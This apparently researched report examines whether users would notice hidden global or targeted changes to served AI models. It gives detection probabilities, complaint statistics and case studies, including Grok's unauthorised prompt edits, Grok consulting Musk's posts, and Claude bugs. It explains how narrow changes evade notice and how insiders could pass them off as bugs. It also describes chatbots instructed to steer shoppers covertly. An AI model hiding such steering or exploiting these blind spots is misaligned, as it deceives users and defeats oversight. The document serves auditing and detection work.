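# Global and Targeted Changes to Served AI Models, and Whether Users Notice Them

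## What can change between a user and an AI model, and for whom

Most people who use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, use one that runs on a company's computers. They reach it through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software send requests and receive answers. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. Other software, called the serving layer, processes each request on its way to the model and each answer on its way back. The serving layer includes routing, filters, settings and any adjustments the company applies while the model runs.

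A company can change the serving layer far faster than it can retrain a model, and companies change it constantly to cut delays, block misuse or obey local laws. A staff member could also change it secretly. Whether users would notice depends a good deal on how many of them the change reaches. That number depends on where the change is made and what information about the user is available at that point.

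### The path of one request

Suppose that a pharmacist at a hospital in Portugal asks a chatbot, through the hospital's account, how long an opened insulin pen keeps at room temperature. When the request arrives, the company can change which version of the product, and which rules, the pharmacist gets. The request is linked to an account, a plan, the hospital's contract and a network address that usually reveals the country. Some services can also single out individuals within an organisation. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can suspend a whole organisation's access to its specialised security models, or one person's access if the customer supplies a "safety identifier" for each person. Companies also infer things that users have not told them. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a method that estimates whether an account's owner is under 18 from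 general topics of conversation, hours of use and the age of the account. If the estimate is under 18, the account gets extra safeguards.

Next, a router may choose which model answers, so a new routing rule can change the answers people get without any change to the models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller models took over. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model.

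Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for particular kinds of request, also check the question. Anthropic runs them on every request to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. If a classifier flags a question about offensive cybersecurity or virology, for example, the app sends it to an older model and tells the user. The API instead blocks the request by default and returns a reason, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). This step sorts questions by topic, and a company can change what a topic covers or what happens to questions within it.

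The software then prepares the model's input by placing the company's instructions, called the system prompt, before the pharmacist's question and adding whatever it has kept of the earlier conversation. It also controls settings such as how much the model reasons before answering. Adding one sentence to the system prompt can change the tone, length or content of every answer that follows.

A provider can also change the running model itself. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal signals to shift its behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights alone. Anthropic named both methods, along with changes to the prompt, when it first described a hidden safeguard in Fable 5. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted that description before Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a visible one. A provider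 can also swap in a quantised copy, which stores the weights with less precision and costs less to run. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of their quantised copies. The classifiers were right between 49% and 52% of the time, which is no better than chance.

The output filter comes last and can stop an answer, cut something out of it or add a notice. By this stage the software may have access to the account, the country, the topic and the answer itself, and a rule can depend on any of them. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, says that a company could switch such conditional changes on and off quickly and apply them to one demographic group, one political party or one person.

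### Global and targeted changes

A global change applies to every user of a product. A targeted change applies only to requests that meet a condition, such as coming from a certain account, region or customer, or concerning a certain topic. A change's scope is the set of requests it affects, and an exposed user is anyone who receives at least one altered answer.

A fault can affect a larger share of users than of requests. In August 2025 Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% at its worst, but about 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", so a person whose first request went to a wrong server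 would probably have the next ones sent there too. As a result, the error affected some users more than others, even though nobody had chosen to target them.

A harmless change makes the kinds of scope easier to compare. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. The table shows four ways a similar instruction could be applied to the pharmacist's chatbot. In the last row, a tenant is a business or public body whose staff use the model under one contract, often in a separate environment.

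| Who gets shorter answers | Condition in the software | Where answers of the old length remain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | None | In last month's conversations, or in another company's product |
| One country | The request comes from Portugal | With a friend who asks from Spain |
| One topic | A classifier marks the question as medical | In the pharmacist's questions about anything else |
| One tenant | The account belongs to the hospital | On the pharmacist's private account at home |

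The pharmacist's request meets all four conditions, and the short answer about insulin could be word for word the same in each case. The pharmacist can't tell from the answer how many other people are getting short answers. That requires a baseline to compare it with, and the last column shows that a different baseline works for each scope. Asking the colleague at the next desk, the most natural check, fails when the change affects only the hospital, because the colleague's answers have become shorter too. An old conversation would work in all four cases, if the pharmacist has kept one and checks it.

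### The same question, a different answer

Even with a good baseline, the same question gets different answers by chance, which is called sampling variation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the answer repeatable.

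In practice, the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt. A provider's computers process many people's requests together in batches, and the size of a batch, which varies with load, changes the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers. Because the chips round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different total. When two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then change too. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in an analysis that Willison quotes, named this varying load as the main reason commercial services give varying answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on four models small enough to run on one chip. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. A fact the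 model is nearly certain of should therefore stay the same between runs, even when the wording around it changes.

How much a model's answers vary between identical runs matters to anyone who thinks they have spotted a change. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts 20 or 30 times each to two small models, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and Meta's llama3.1-8b, and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. At a temperature of 0.7, the result was about 99% for both models, meaning nearly every run produced new wording. At zero, it fell to 24% for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b, while a model that always gave the same answer would have scored 3% to 5%. These figures count any difference in wording, including harmless paraphrase, and both models are old. But answers can also differ in substance. *Stochastic CHAOS*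 (2026) cites earlier measurements in which accuracy on the same test, at a temperature of zero, shifted by double-digit percentages between runs.

The pharmacist can therefore learn almost nothing from one short answer. Forty short answers, compared with forty longer ones from earlier, would be good evidence that something had changed, but would not show why.

### Why companies treat users differently

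Many differences between users are deliberate and have good reasons behind them. Some of the largest are for safety. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards on, and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, such as defenders of critical software, with some of those safeguards lifted. OpenAI makes finer distinctions in Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity work. In the programme's higher tier, GPT-6.2 Astra refuses fewer requests, but only after OpenAI has approved the organisation, an administrator has enabled the user or project, and the request itself has the option switched on. The same employee can therefore be refused with the option off and get an answer to the same question with it on.

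Staged releases also create differences between users. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans for about two weeks and then charge for it separately until it had more capacity, while API customers had full access from the first day. Data retention agreements also affect which requests get an answer. When OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data, it adds checks on individual requests to its usual monitoring for cyber misuse.

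A model's behavior can also vary by country. OpenAI has piloted a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that draws on the local curriculum. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that local versions may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the company promises to tell the user in each response what kind of information is missing and why.

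Two users can get different answers for many legitimate reasons, so a difference alone doesn't prove that anything improper happened. It is more informative to compare a model's behaviour with what the company has publicly promised. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI commits to further openness when it adapts behaviour significantly through system prompts or because of local law. If ChatGPT stopped discussing a topic in one country without any notice, OpenAI would be breaking that commitment. However, this comparison covers only what a company has chosen to promise. Forethought argues that AI companies have made no clear pledge against hidden, conditional changes in the serving layer, and proposes "system specs" that would bind the whole deployed system and not just the trained model.

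### A fault, a policy or an insider

If the pharmacist establishes that answers at the hospital have become shorter than elsewhere, and that no published rule explains the difference, the cause could be a fault, which nobody intended. It could also be an authorised policy, which the people responsible for the product decided on, whether or not they told anyone. Or it could be the work of an insider, someone who uses legitimate access to the company's systems for an unauthorised purpose. The system prompt might contain the same sentence in all three cases, which differ in who put it there and with whose approval.

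Claude Code's troubles in the spring of 2026 show how little of this is visible from outside the company. Users complained for weeks that the tool had got worse, and some accused the company of hiding something. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-April Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, pointed to deliberate changes in how much reasoning the model did. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later gave three causes. Two were authorised changes: a lower default for reasoning effort, which the company had explained in the product, and the 100-word limit. The third was a bug. Software meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour kept clearing it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent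 decline. Even Anthropic's own engineers, with access to the code, took more than a week to find and confirm the bug.

They had also struggled at first to tell these complaints from the usual ones. The same thing had happened the summer before, when three infrastructure bugs initially looked like normal variation in performance, according to the software news site InfoQ (2025).

Anthropic has not reported any insider involvement in either episode. But if a rogue employee had added the 100-word limit, users would have seen the same short answers and made the same complaints. That similarity affects deniability, meaning how easily someone can pass off a discovered change as a bug, a test or another person's decision. Such an excuse sounds plausible because real bugs and tests are so common in this business, and only internal records can refute it.

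### Does it matter which layer changed?

Several of the best-documented incidents involved changes to system prompts or product settings, not to the running model. One involved Claude Code in 2026. In another, in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which the company blamed on an unauthorised edit to the prompt. Someone worried about steering vectors might doubt that these cases are relevant.

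Users see only a model's answers, so whether they can notice a change depends on how many answers it alters and how odd those answers look. Neither can be inferred from which part of the system was changed. Grok's outbursts and the 100-word limit both came from a line in a prompt. Anyone could see that the outbursts were wrong, but the limit passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance. Changes deeper in the system also vary in how visible they are. In the summer of 2025, one of Anthropic's bugs put obvious Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, while misrouted requests made answers only somewhat worse.

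The layer where a change is made matters indirectly, because it limits how far the change can spread. The 100-word limit was in the instructions of Claude Code and a few related products, so customers who called the same models through the API never received it. Comparing those products with the API would have shown the difference.

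## Estimating whether users will notice a change

The pharmacist in Portugal could have spotted the shorter answers by opening an old conversation or asking a friend in Spain, but few people run such checks. More often, a change is discovered through crowd detection, in which ordinary users happen to notice odd answers, compare them and report them publicly, without any organised audit. Whether this works depends mainly on how many people get altered answers and how likely each of them is to speak up.

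### The chance of at least one report

Let n be the number of exposed users, and p the probability that any one of them notices the change and reports it in public within some period, say a month. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − p. If people act independently, all n of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The expected number of reports is n × p. When this is well below 1, it is also very nearly the probability of getting at least one report.

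As an illustration, if a product has 10 million users and p is 1 in 100,000, a global change would produce about 100 reports, and the chance of no reports would be negligible. A change that reached 0.03% of users would expose 3,000 people and have a 3% chance of producing at least one report. If it reached only the pharmacist's hospital, a tenant with 200 staff, the chance would be 0.2%. With this value of p, a change has to reach about 69,000 people before a report becomes more likely than not, and about 300,000 before the chance passes 95%.

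Complaints on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum offer a rough check on the figure of 1 in 100,000. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. Around the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 1,332 posts expressed anger at a version of the product, dismay at the loss of the older GPT-4o model, or distress over missing conversations. ChatGPT had close to a billion users, so roughly one in 750,000 posted such a complaint on that forum. Including complaints made elsewhere would raise this rate, but OpenAI had announced the change, and it was hard to miss. For a mild, unannounced change, 1 in 100,000 may be too high.

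Since p is so uncertain, anyone using the formula should try values ten times higher and ten times lower. For the 3,000 exposed users, the chance of a report ranges from 26% if p is 1 in 10,000 to 0.3% if p is 1 in a million. For the hospital, it ranges from 2% to 0.02%. The narrow change probably goes unnoticed by the public across this whole range. The global change is less predictable than it first looked, because a p of 1 in a million yields only ten reports, which are easy to overlook.

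### Background complaints

Users complain about falling quality even when a chatbot hasn't changed. Suppose they post an average of 400 unrelated complaints a month. If the complaints are independent, the monthly total varies by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, or 20. A global change that adds 100 complaints would raise the total in a typical month to 500, which is five standard deviations above average and would almost never happen by chance.

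If the change reaches 16% of users, it exposes 1.6 million people and adds about 16 reports, so at least one report is practically certain. But a monthly total of 416 complaints instead of 400 is within normal variation. If an analyst raised an alarm whenever complaints passed 440, the global change would trigger it more than 99% of the time and the 16% change about 12% of the time. A month with no change would trigger it about 2% of the time. Someone will have described the problem accurately in public, but readers will have no reason to believe that report over the other 400.

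A background of this size is plausible. In the Reddit data, 3.0% of posts mentioned a recent drop in quality, or nearly four a day on one forum. By November 2025 the share was 5.0%. The background also varies much more than the square-root rule implies, because complaints come in waves. The forum had a median of 107 posts a day but averaged about 700 after the GPT-5 release. If the standard deviation of the monthly total were 60 instead of 20, 100 extra reports would be less than two standard deviations, and a global change could be mistaken for ordinary variation. An auditor therefore learns little from forum complaints in the weeks after a major release.

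A change becomes easier to detect as reports accumulate. If the 16% change adds 16 reports every month, the total excess grows in proportion to time, while chance variation grows only with the square root of time. The excess would reach two standard deviations after about six months and three after about 14. This works only if the background stays stable and users keep complaining, but they may well get used to the new answers.

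The same researchers built a monitor for such slow trends, using statistical tests that an analyst can check every day without accumulating false alarms. They ran it on the old Reddit posts, where signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT began to increase in May 2024. The monitor would have raised an alert in October. Even a tool made for the purpose would therefore have taken about five months to detect the trend, though this was still months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue.

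Someone also has to collect and count users' reports. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no public system in mainstream use that gathers individual reports about an AI product and analyses them together. US health agencies do this for vaccines, collecting reports of side effects and investigating when one appears more often than its baseline frequency. For chatbots, it happens informally on social media, where likes and reposts bring similar complaints together. This favours widespread faults that make funny or shocking posts, such as the flattery that a GPT-4o update produced in April 2025. Dai and colleagues warn that other failures "might only affect a small slice of users" and never make a popular post.

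Sorting complaints by group can partly make up for this. Suppose the 16% of users affected are all the users in one country. That country normally accounts for 64 of the 400 complaints, with a standard deviation of 8. The 16 extra complaints put the country's count two standard deviations above normal, but they put the overall count less than one above. In vaccine monitoring, for example, doctors first noticed that heart inflammation seemed common after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the reports showed that the raised risk was limited to younger men.

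However, some groups complain more readily than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, allow for this with a test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If no group over-reports by more than 25% relative to the average, then a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports must be suffering harm at 1.4 times the average rate or more. In the example above, the country has 16% of the users and sends 80 of the 416 reports, which is 1.2 times its expected share, so its people might just be quicker to complain. Sorting reports also requires them to mention the relevant feature, and few people would think to mention their employer's contract. The hospital's expected number of reports is 0.002, so it has nothing to sort.

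### Comparing answers with another user

It is tempting to think that users catch a global change because millions of them can compare answers, while a narrow change escapes because only a few can. This gets the role of comparison wrong. Let f be the exposed share of users. If two users chosen at random compare answers, the first is affected and the second is not with probability f(1 − f). The reverse is equally likely, so they fall on opposite sides of the change with probability

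2f(1 − f)

The chance that two randomly chosen users have different versions of a model peaks at 50%, when the change affects half of all users, and falls to zero when it affects everyone. After a global change, two users who compare their experiences will find that they match, which may reassure them.

People notice a global change by comparing the model's answers with other baselines, such as an old conversation, a rival product, the company's published promises or common sense. Few people keep old answers to the exact question they want to check, and rival products also differ for other reasons. Common sense helps people notice a chatbot that brings up South African politics in an unrelated conversation, but it doesn't help much when a chatbot recommends the second-best headphones.

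The table puts the calculations together for 10 million users, a 1 in 100,000 chance of noticing and reporting, and 400 background complaints.

| Exposed users | Expected reports | Chance of at least one report | Excess over background, in standard deviations | Random pairs on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | 100 | Over 99.9% | 5 | None |
| 1.6 million (16%) | 16 | Over 99.9% | 0.8 | 27% |
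| 3,000 (0.03%) | 0.03 | 3% | Almost none | 0.06% |
| 200 (one tenant) | 0.002 | 0.2% | Almost none | 0.004% |

The percentages at the bottom of the last column are tiny because affected users are rare, which makes mixed pairs rare too. But an affected user who compares answers with a random stranger has a better than 99.9% chance of picking someone unaffected. Almost everyone else can therefore help prove that a targeted change happened, which is not true of a global change.

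But people tend to ask colleagues rather than random strangers. If nine out of ten people the pharmacist might ask also work at the hospital, only one comparison in ten would be with someone who gets unaltered answers. The pharmacist also needs a reason to doubt the answer before asking anyone, and the answer may look ordinary.

### Who notices, and what they notice

Users differ in how likely they are to notice a change, which the estimates so far have ignored. A pharmacist, for example, is far more likely than a patient to spot a wrong storage time for insulin. The expected number of reports is the sum of the individual chances, so a few experts can add more to it than many other users combined. Suppose that five of the hospital's 200 staff each have a 1 in 100 chance of noticing and reporting, while the rest remain at 1 in 100,000. The chance of at least one report rises from 0.2% to about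 5%. An estimate for a specialist tenant should therefore give more weight to what its staff know and what they use the model for than to how many of them there are.

There is little direct evidence on whether expertise helps people notice a change. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) provides indirect evidence from a survey, in which 44 of 100 researchers who collect written answers from paid participants online had seen answers they took to be written by AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, significantly higher than among those with one or two years. Their academic field made no significant difference. Experience may make people better at spotting AI writing, but the more experienced researchers had probably also read many more answers, and so had more chances to come across a suspicious one.

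The formula also treats users as independent, but colleagues who all get the same altered answers can reassure one another that nothing is wrong. As long as each person's chance of reporting stays at 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one of them reports cannot exceed the sum of those chances, 0.2%, however strongly they influence one another. It could be as low as 1 in 100,000, the same as for one person, if all 200 people at the hospital always reacted alike.

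Users can also influence each other in ways that raise p. One suspicious colleague may prompt a whole department to check the model's answers, and a popular post can send thousands of people back to test a chatbot. Staff may also complain privately to their IT department, which can take the matter to the provider. Since p counts only public reports, it can understate the chance that the provider hears of the problem.

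Subtle changes lower p, whether they are global or targeted. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured by how much in an online shopping experiment. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book through either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models of the time. The researchers had randomly designated one in five books as sponsored. Some participants got a chatbot instructed to push the sponsored books, and others got one that was also instructed to hide what it was doing.

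Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any steering. When the chatbot pushed sponsored books openly, 22.3% said yes, compared with 14.6% when it concealed its intent. Concealment also weakened the effect, with 40.7% of people choosing a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% when the chatbot pushed openly. Both figures were well above the 20% expected from random choice.

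If a hidden change became harder to notice by the same proportion, about a third, and nothing else about p changed, the 100 reports in the global example would fall to about 65. That would still be more than three standard deviations above a steady background, but only about one above the more variable background described earlier, where an analyst could not tell it from an ordinary month.

These people were asked directly, minutes after the event, which makes noticing much easier than in daily life. Reporting a change publicly is a far bigger step than noticing it. If 14.6% of people would notice when asked, and one in 14,600 of those who notice reports it, then p is 1 in 100,000. Most of the uncertainty in p therefore comes from whether people stop to wonder and whether they bother to tell anyone.

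Salvi and colleagues also scored how accurately people identified the promoted books, giving a zero to anyone who noticed nothing. They found an average accuracy of 17.9% with the openly pushy chatbot and 9.5% with the secretive one. When they told participants in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and labeled each one "Sponsored", accuracy rose only to 35.1%.

People also suspected steering when there was little to notice. One version of the chatbot only listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. The published scores imply that about one in ten users of that version felt steered, but they identified the sponsored books about as often as they would have by guessing. Such suspicions add to the background complaints and make correct complaints harder to identify.

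The experiment covered a single session and a cheap purchase. People might become more suspicious or more trusting over months of use. Tang and Shin (2026) were similarly pessimistic in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, after studying chatbots they had trained to work personalised advertising into their replies.

### When everyone's answers differ anyway

Comparing the answers that two users get is useful only if unaffected users would normally get the same answer. Many chatbots now adapt their answers to the user, drawing on saved memories, past conversations and personal instructions. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, tested how much difference this makes. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States and asked each to paste the same 13 questions into their own account, starting a new chat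 every time. Nine questions asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies, and four came from standard tests of knowledge and ethics. They also sent the questions to the same models through the API, with no memory of any user or earlier conversation.

Tesla appeared in 93% of the answers about companies in the stateless runs, but in 35% of those in users' own sessions. Patagonia, the clothing company, fell from 91% to 37%. Answers to factual questions varied too. Users' sessions gave all four possible answers to one multiple-choice question in medicine, although the researchers had chosen the questions because the models already answered them inconsistently.

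In stateless sessions, where 93% of answers name Tesla, the formula for mixed pairs shows that two answers disagree about it 2 × 0.93 × 0.07, or 13%, of the time. In personal sessions, where 35% name it, they disagree about 46% of the time, even without tampering. If a hidden change removed Tesla from one group's answers, an affected and an unaffected answer would differ 93% of the time in stateless sessions, so a difference would be a good clue. In personal sessions they would differ only 35% of the time, less often than two unaffected answers do. A difference between two people's answers would then be, if anything, evidence against a hidden change.

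The exact figures deserve some caution because only 800 of the 1,606 people who began the survey finished it. Some of the others were unwilling to log in to a chatbot. The researchers also checked a sample of 50 shared conversations and could use 32. Of those, 27 contained a proper answer to the right question, and four included earlier conversation, against the instructions. Neither problem seems likely to explain a gap of 58 percentage points.

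The share of the gap that comes from personalisation is harder to estimate. Adding invented user profiles to the API requests made the answers at least as varied as those in users' own sessions, which suggests that personal context can have an effect this large. But an app also differs from an API in its system prompt and settings, which could also contribute to the gap. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) builds on this study and argues the broader point stated in its title. Both models in the original experiment, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

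Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* describes a later test by the research firm SparkToro and Gumshoe.ai, a company that sells tools for tracking AI answers. Hundreds of volunteers used their usual settings to run 12 requests for brand recommendations on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. Together, they ran each request 60 to 100 times per service. ChatGPT and Google's AI search each gave the same list of brands less than 1% of the time. The test did not separate personalisation from sampling variation, but a user comparing two lists sees the combined effect of both.

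A user who does find a difference will also struggle to explain it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on the effects of personalised chatbots, the researchers used a system prompt to instruct the model to show what it knew about a person through its content, tone and suggestions, without stating it. Someone who gets such an answer may not realise that it is tailored, and cannot easily work out what went into it. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) points out that OpenAI's help pages do not explain how ChatGPT selects material from past chats or combines several memories. "It's probably just personalisation" is therefore a reasonable reply to almost anyone who reports an odd answer, and users may well reach the same conclusion before they report anything.

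Frequencies across many answers are much more stable than single answers. When SparkToro asked 142 people to write their own request for headphones for a travelling relative, few of the requests looked alike, but Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. In the Tesla example, the company would appear about 35 times in 100 answers to unaffected users and never in 100 answers to affected users. The difference would be obvious to anyone who collected the 200 answers and knew which group each came from, but casual users do neither.

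Comparing users affected by a change with other users works only if the two groups are alike in other ways. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) collected 10.5 million answers from seven models while varying the cues each model had about the user's age, gender or ethnicity. In one health question, Google's Gemma 3 answered yes to a user with a man's name and no to a user with a woman's name. When it saw the users' earlier conversations instead of their names, it answered yes to both. If most of the affected users in a comparison are women and most of the others are men, a difference like this could be mistaken for a hidden change or could mask one.

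## Learning from changes that users did notice

Nobody has measured p, the chance that an exposed user notices and reports a change, for a live chatbot, but past incidents can show how long discovery took and what revealed each change. Between February 2025 and June 2026, users of products from xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI noticed several changes, most of them unannounced. Some drew attention within hours, while others were hard to tell apart from the usual complaints for weeks. xAI attributed two of the changes to unauthorised edits. The rest are also relevant to insider threats, because users see the same symptoms whatever the cause.

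### Odd answers in public

Grok has an account on the social network X, where anyone can tag it and get a public reply. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt behind those replies so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic. For a few hours, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one case in which a baseball podcast's account had asked for a shortstop's statistics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes a reply that discussed murder rates among white farmers and an anti-apartheid song in response to a question about a baseball player's salary.

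The edit was in the prompt for the whole reply account, so it could affect anyone who tagged Grok. The replies were also public, so thousands of people, including journalists, could see an altered one and report it, whereas only one person reads an altered answer from a private chatbot. People could tell something was wrong by common sense, without comparing the reply to an old answer or one from a second account.

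Platformer reported that the replies stopped within hours and that someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then posted a statement late on 15 May, less than two days after the edit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, and its promise of further checks. The statement did not name the person responsible or, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out, say what had happened to the staff involved. Outsiders could see within hours that something had changed, but they know only what xAI has told them about who approved it.

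The edit may have had effects beyond the obvious symptom. Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same edit was responsible. An investigator who looks only at the strangest answers may underestimate how much a change affected.

xAI had given the same explanation, an unauthorised edit, for an incident in February 2025. On that occasion the system prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. This change was limited to one topic, and the answers it produced could easily have passed for ordinary ones. Users found it because the instruction itself turned up in the text of Grok's reasoning.

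In July 2025, within about a day of Grok 4's release, users noticed from a similar trace that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. The steps that Grok displayed included a search of X for Musk's posts about the conflict. When Willison asked which side "one" should support, the steps did not mention Musk. The behaviour therefore depended on the topic and the wording, but not on who was asking. Anyone with access could check the claim in a minute by typing in the question and looking for the search.

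Without the displayed steps, users would have seen only a one-word answer, with no hint of how Grok had reached it. Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to consult Musk. Less than a week after the release, xAI said that the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and had looked for what the company or Musk might think. xAI then changed the prompt. If xAI's account is right, nobody had added a rule about contested topics, and an auditor searching for an unauthorised edit would have found none.

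### Faults that resembled ordinary variation

The three faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025 were much harder to diagnose. On 5 August, Anthropic's software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests. Some users began complaining about quality in early August, but Anthropic struggled to distinguish their reports from the usual feedback.

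On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share of misrouted requests peaked two days later, at 16% for an hour. Complaints jumped on the 29th. Anthropic staff knew that complaints were rising but did not immediately connect the jump with a change they considered standard.

By then two more faults had begun. A misconfiguration introduced on some servers on 25 August was putting the stray Thai and Chinese characters into English answers. It affected two of the larger Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week. Also on 25 August, Anthropic released new code for choosing tokens, which triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The bug could remove the model's most likely next token from consideration. This depended on factors such as batch size,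 so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that each bug "produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates". An analyst who counted all complaints together would have seen a rise with no obvious starting point. Sorting the complaints by symptom would have helped, at least with the stray characters, which are easy to search for and usually indicate a fault.

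Sticky routing added to the confusion. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 requests, and 0.8% of all the requests, or 800, go to the wrong servers. If the software routed every request separately, about 55% of these people would have at least one request misrouted, and most of them would have only one or two. If routing were perfectly sticky, all 800 misrouted requests would come from the same eight people. Those eight would have strong evidence of a problem, but almost everyone they asked would say the model was fine. The real system was somewhere between these two cases.

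Sticky routing also makes repeating a question from one account less likely to reveal misrouting. In the worst hour, 20 separately routed requests would have had a 97% chance of including at least one that went to a wrong server. With perfectly sticky routing, 20 requests from one account would have had only a 16% chance, the same as a single request. Repeating a question helps average out sampling variation, but it can't replace asking from several accounts.

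Customers could also reach Sonnet 4 through other companies' cloud services, where the routing fault was far rarer. It peaked at 0.18% of the model's requests on Amazon Bedrock, compared with 16% on Anthropic's own service, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A business that used Claude through Bedrock therefore had good reason to doubt the complaints. A business with access to both Bedrock and Anthropic's service could have used Bedrock as a baseline.

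Anthropic's own tests did not show the decline that users described. The company relied on evaluations, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and the results were noisy. Claude also tended to recover from isolated mistakes, so it could still pass a task that it had partly got wrong. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find the examples needed to identify the bugs.

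Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a 9 September entry in its public incident log, described two bugs the company had already fixed and thanked users for the detailed reports that helped isolate them. On 12 September the company added that one of the two had also affected an older model, Claude Opus 3. It published the full postmortem, covering all three bugs, on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug started. The first entry therefore understated how many bugs there were and how many models they affected.

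Many users had accused Anthropic of secretly running a cheaper copy of the model. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. If that is true, these users correctly noticed that the answers had got worse but misidentified the reason.

### When the company could not reproduce the problem

The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 overlapped only briefly. The lower default for reasoning effort lasted from 4 March to 7 April, the bug that kept clearing Claude's old reasoning from 26 March to 10 April, and the 100-word limit from 16 to 20 April. Users could be affected by one change, two or none, depending on the date and how they worked. For almost a week in mid-April, none of the three affected anyone who had installed the latest update, but complaints from that week would have looked much like the others.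 According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users reported "wildly different symptoms".

The reasoning bug affected only people who returned to a session after leaving it idle for more than an hour. Willison (2026) often does this, sometimes after a day or longer, and had 11 such sessions open when the explanation came out. Two colleagues with the same employer, country and subscription could therefore honestly disagree about whether Claude Code had become forgetful, if only one of them left sessions idle. Sorting complaints by customer or region would not have explained the disagreement, and few people would think to mention in a bug report that they had taken a break.

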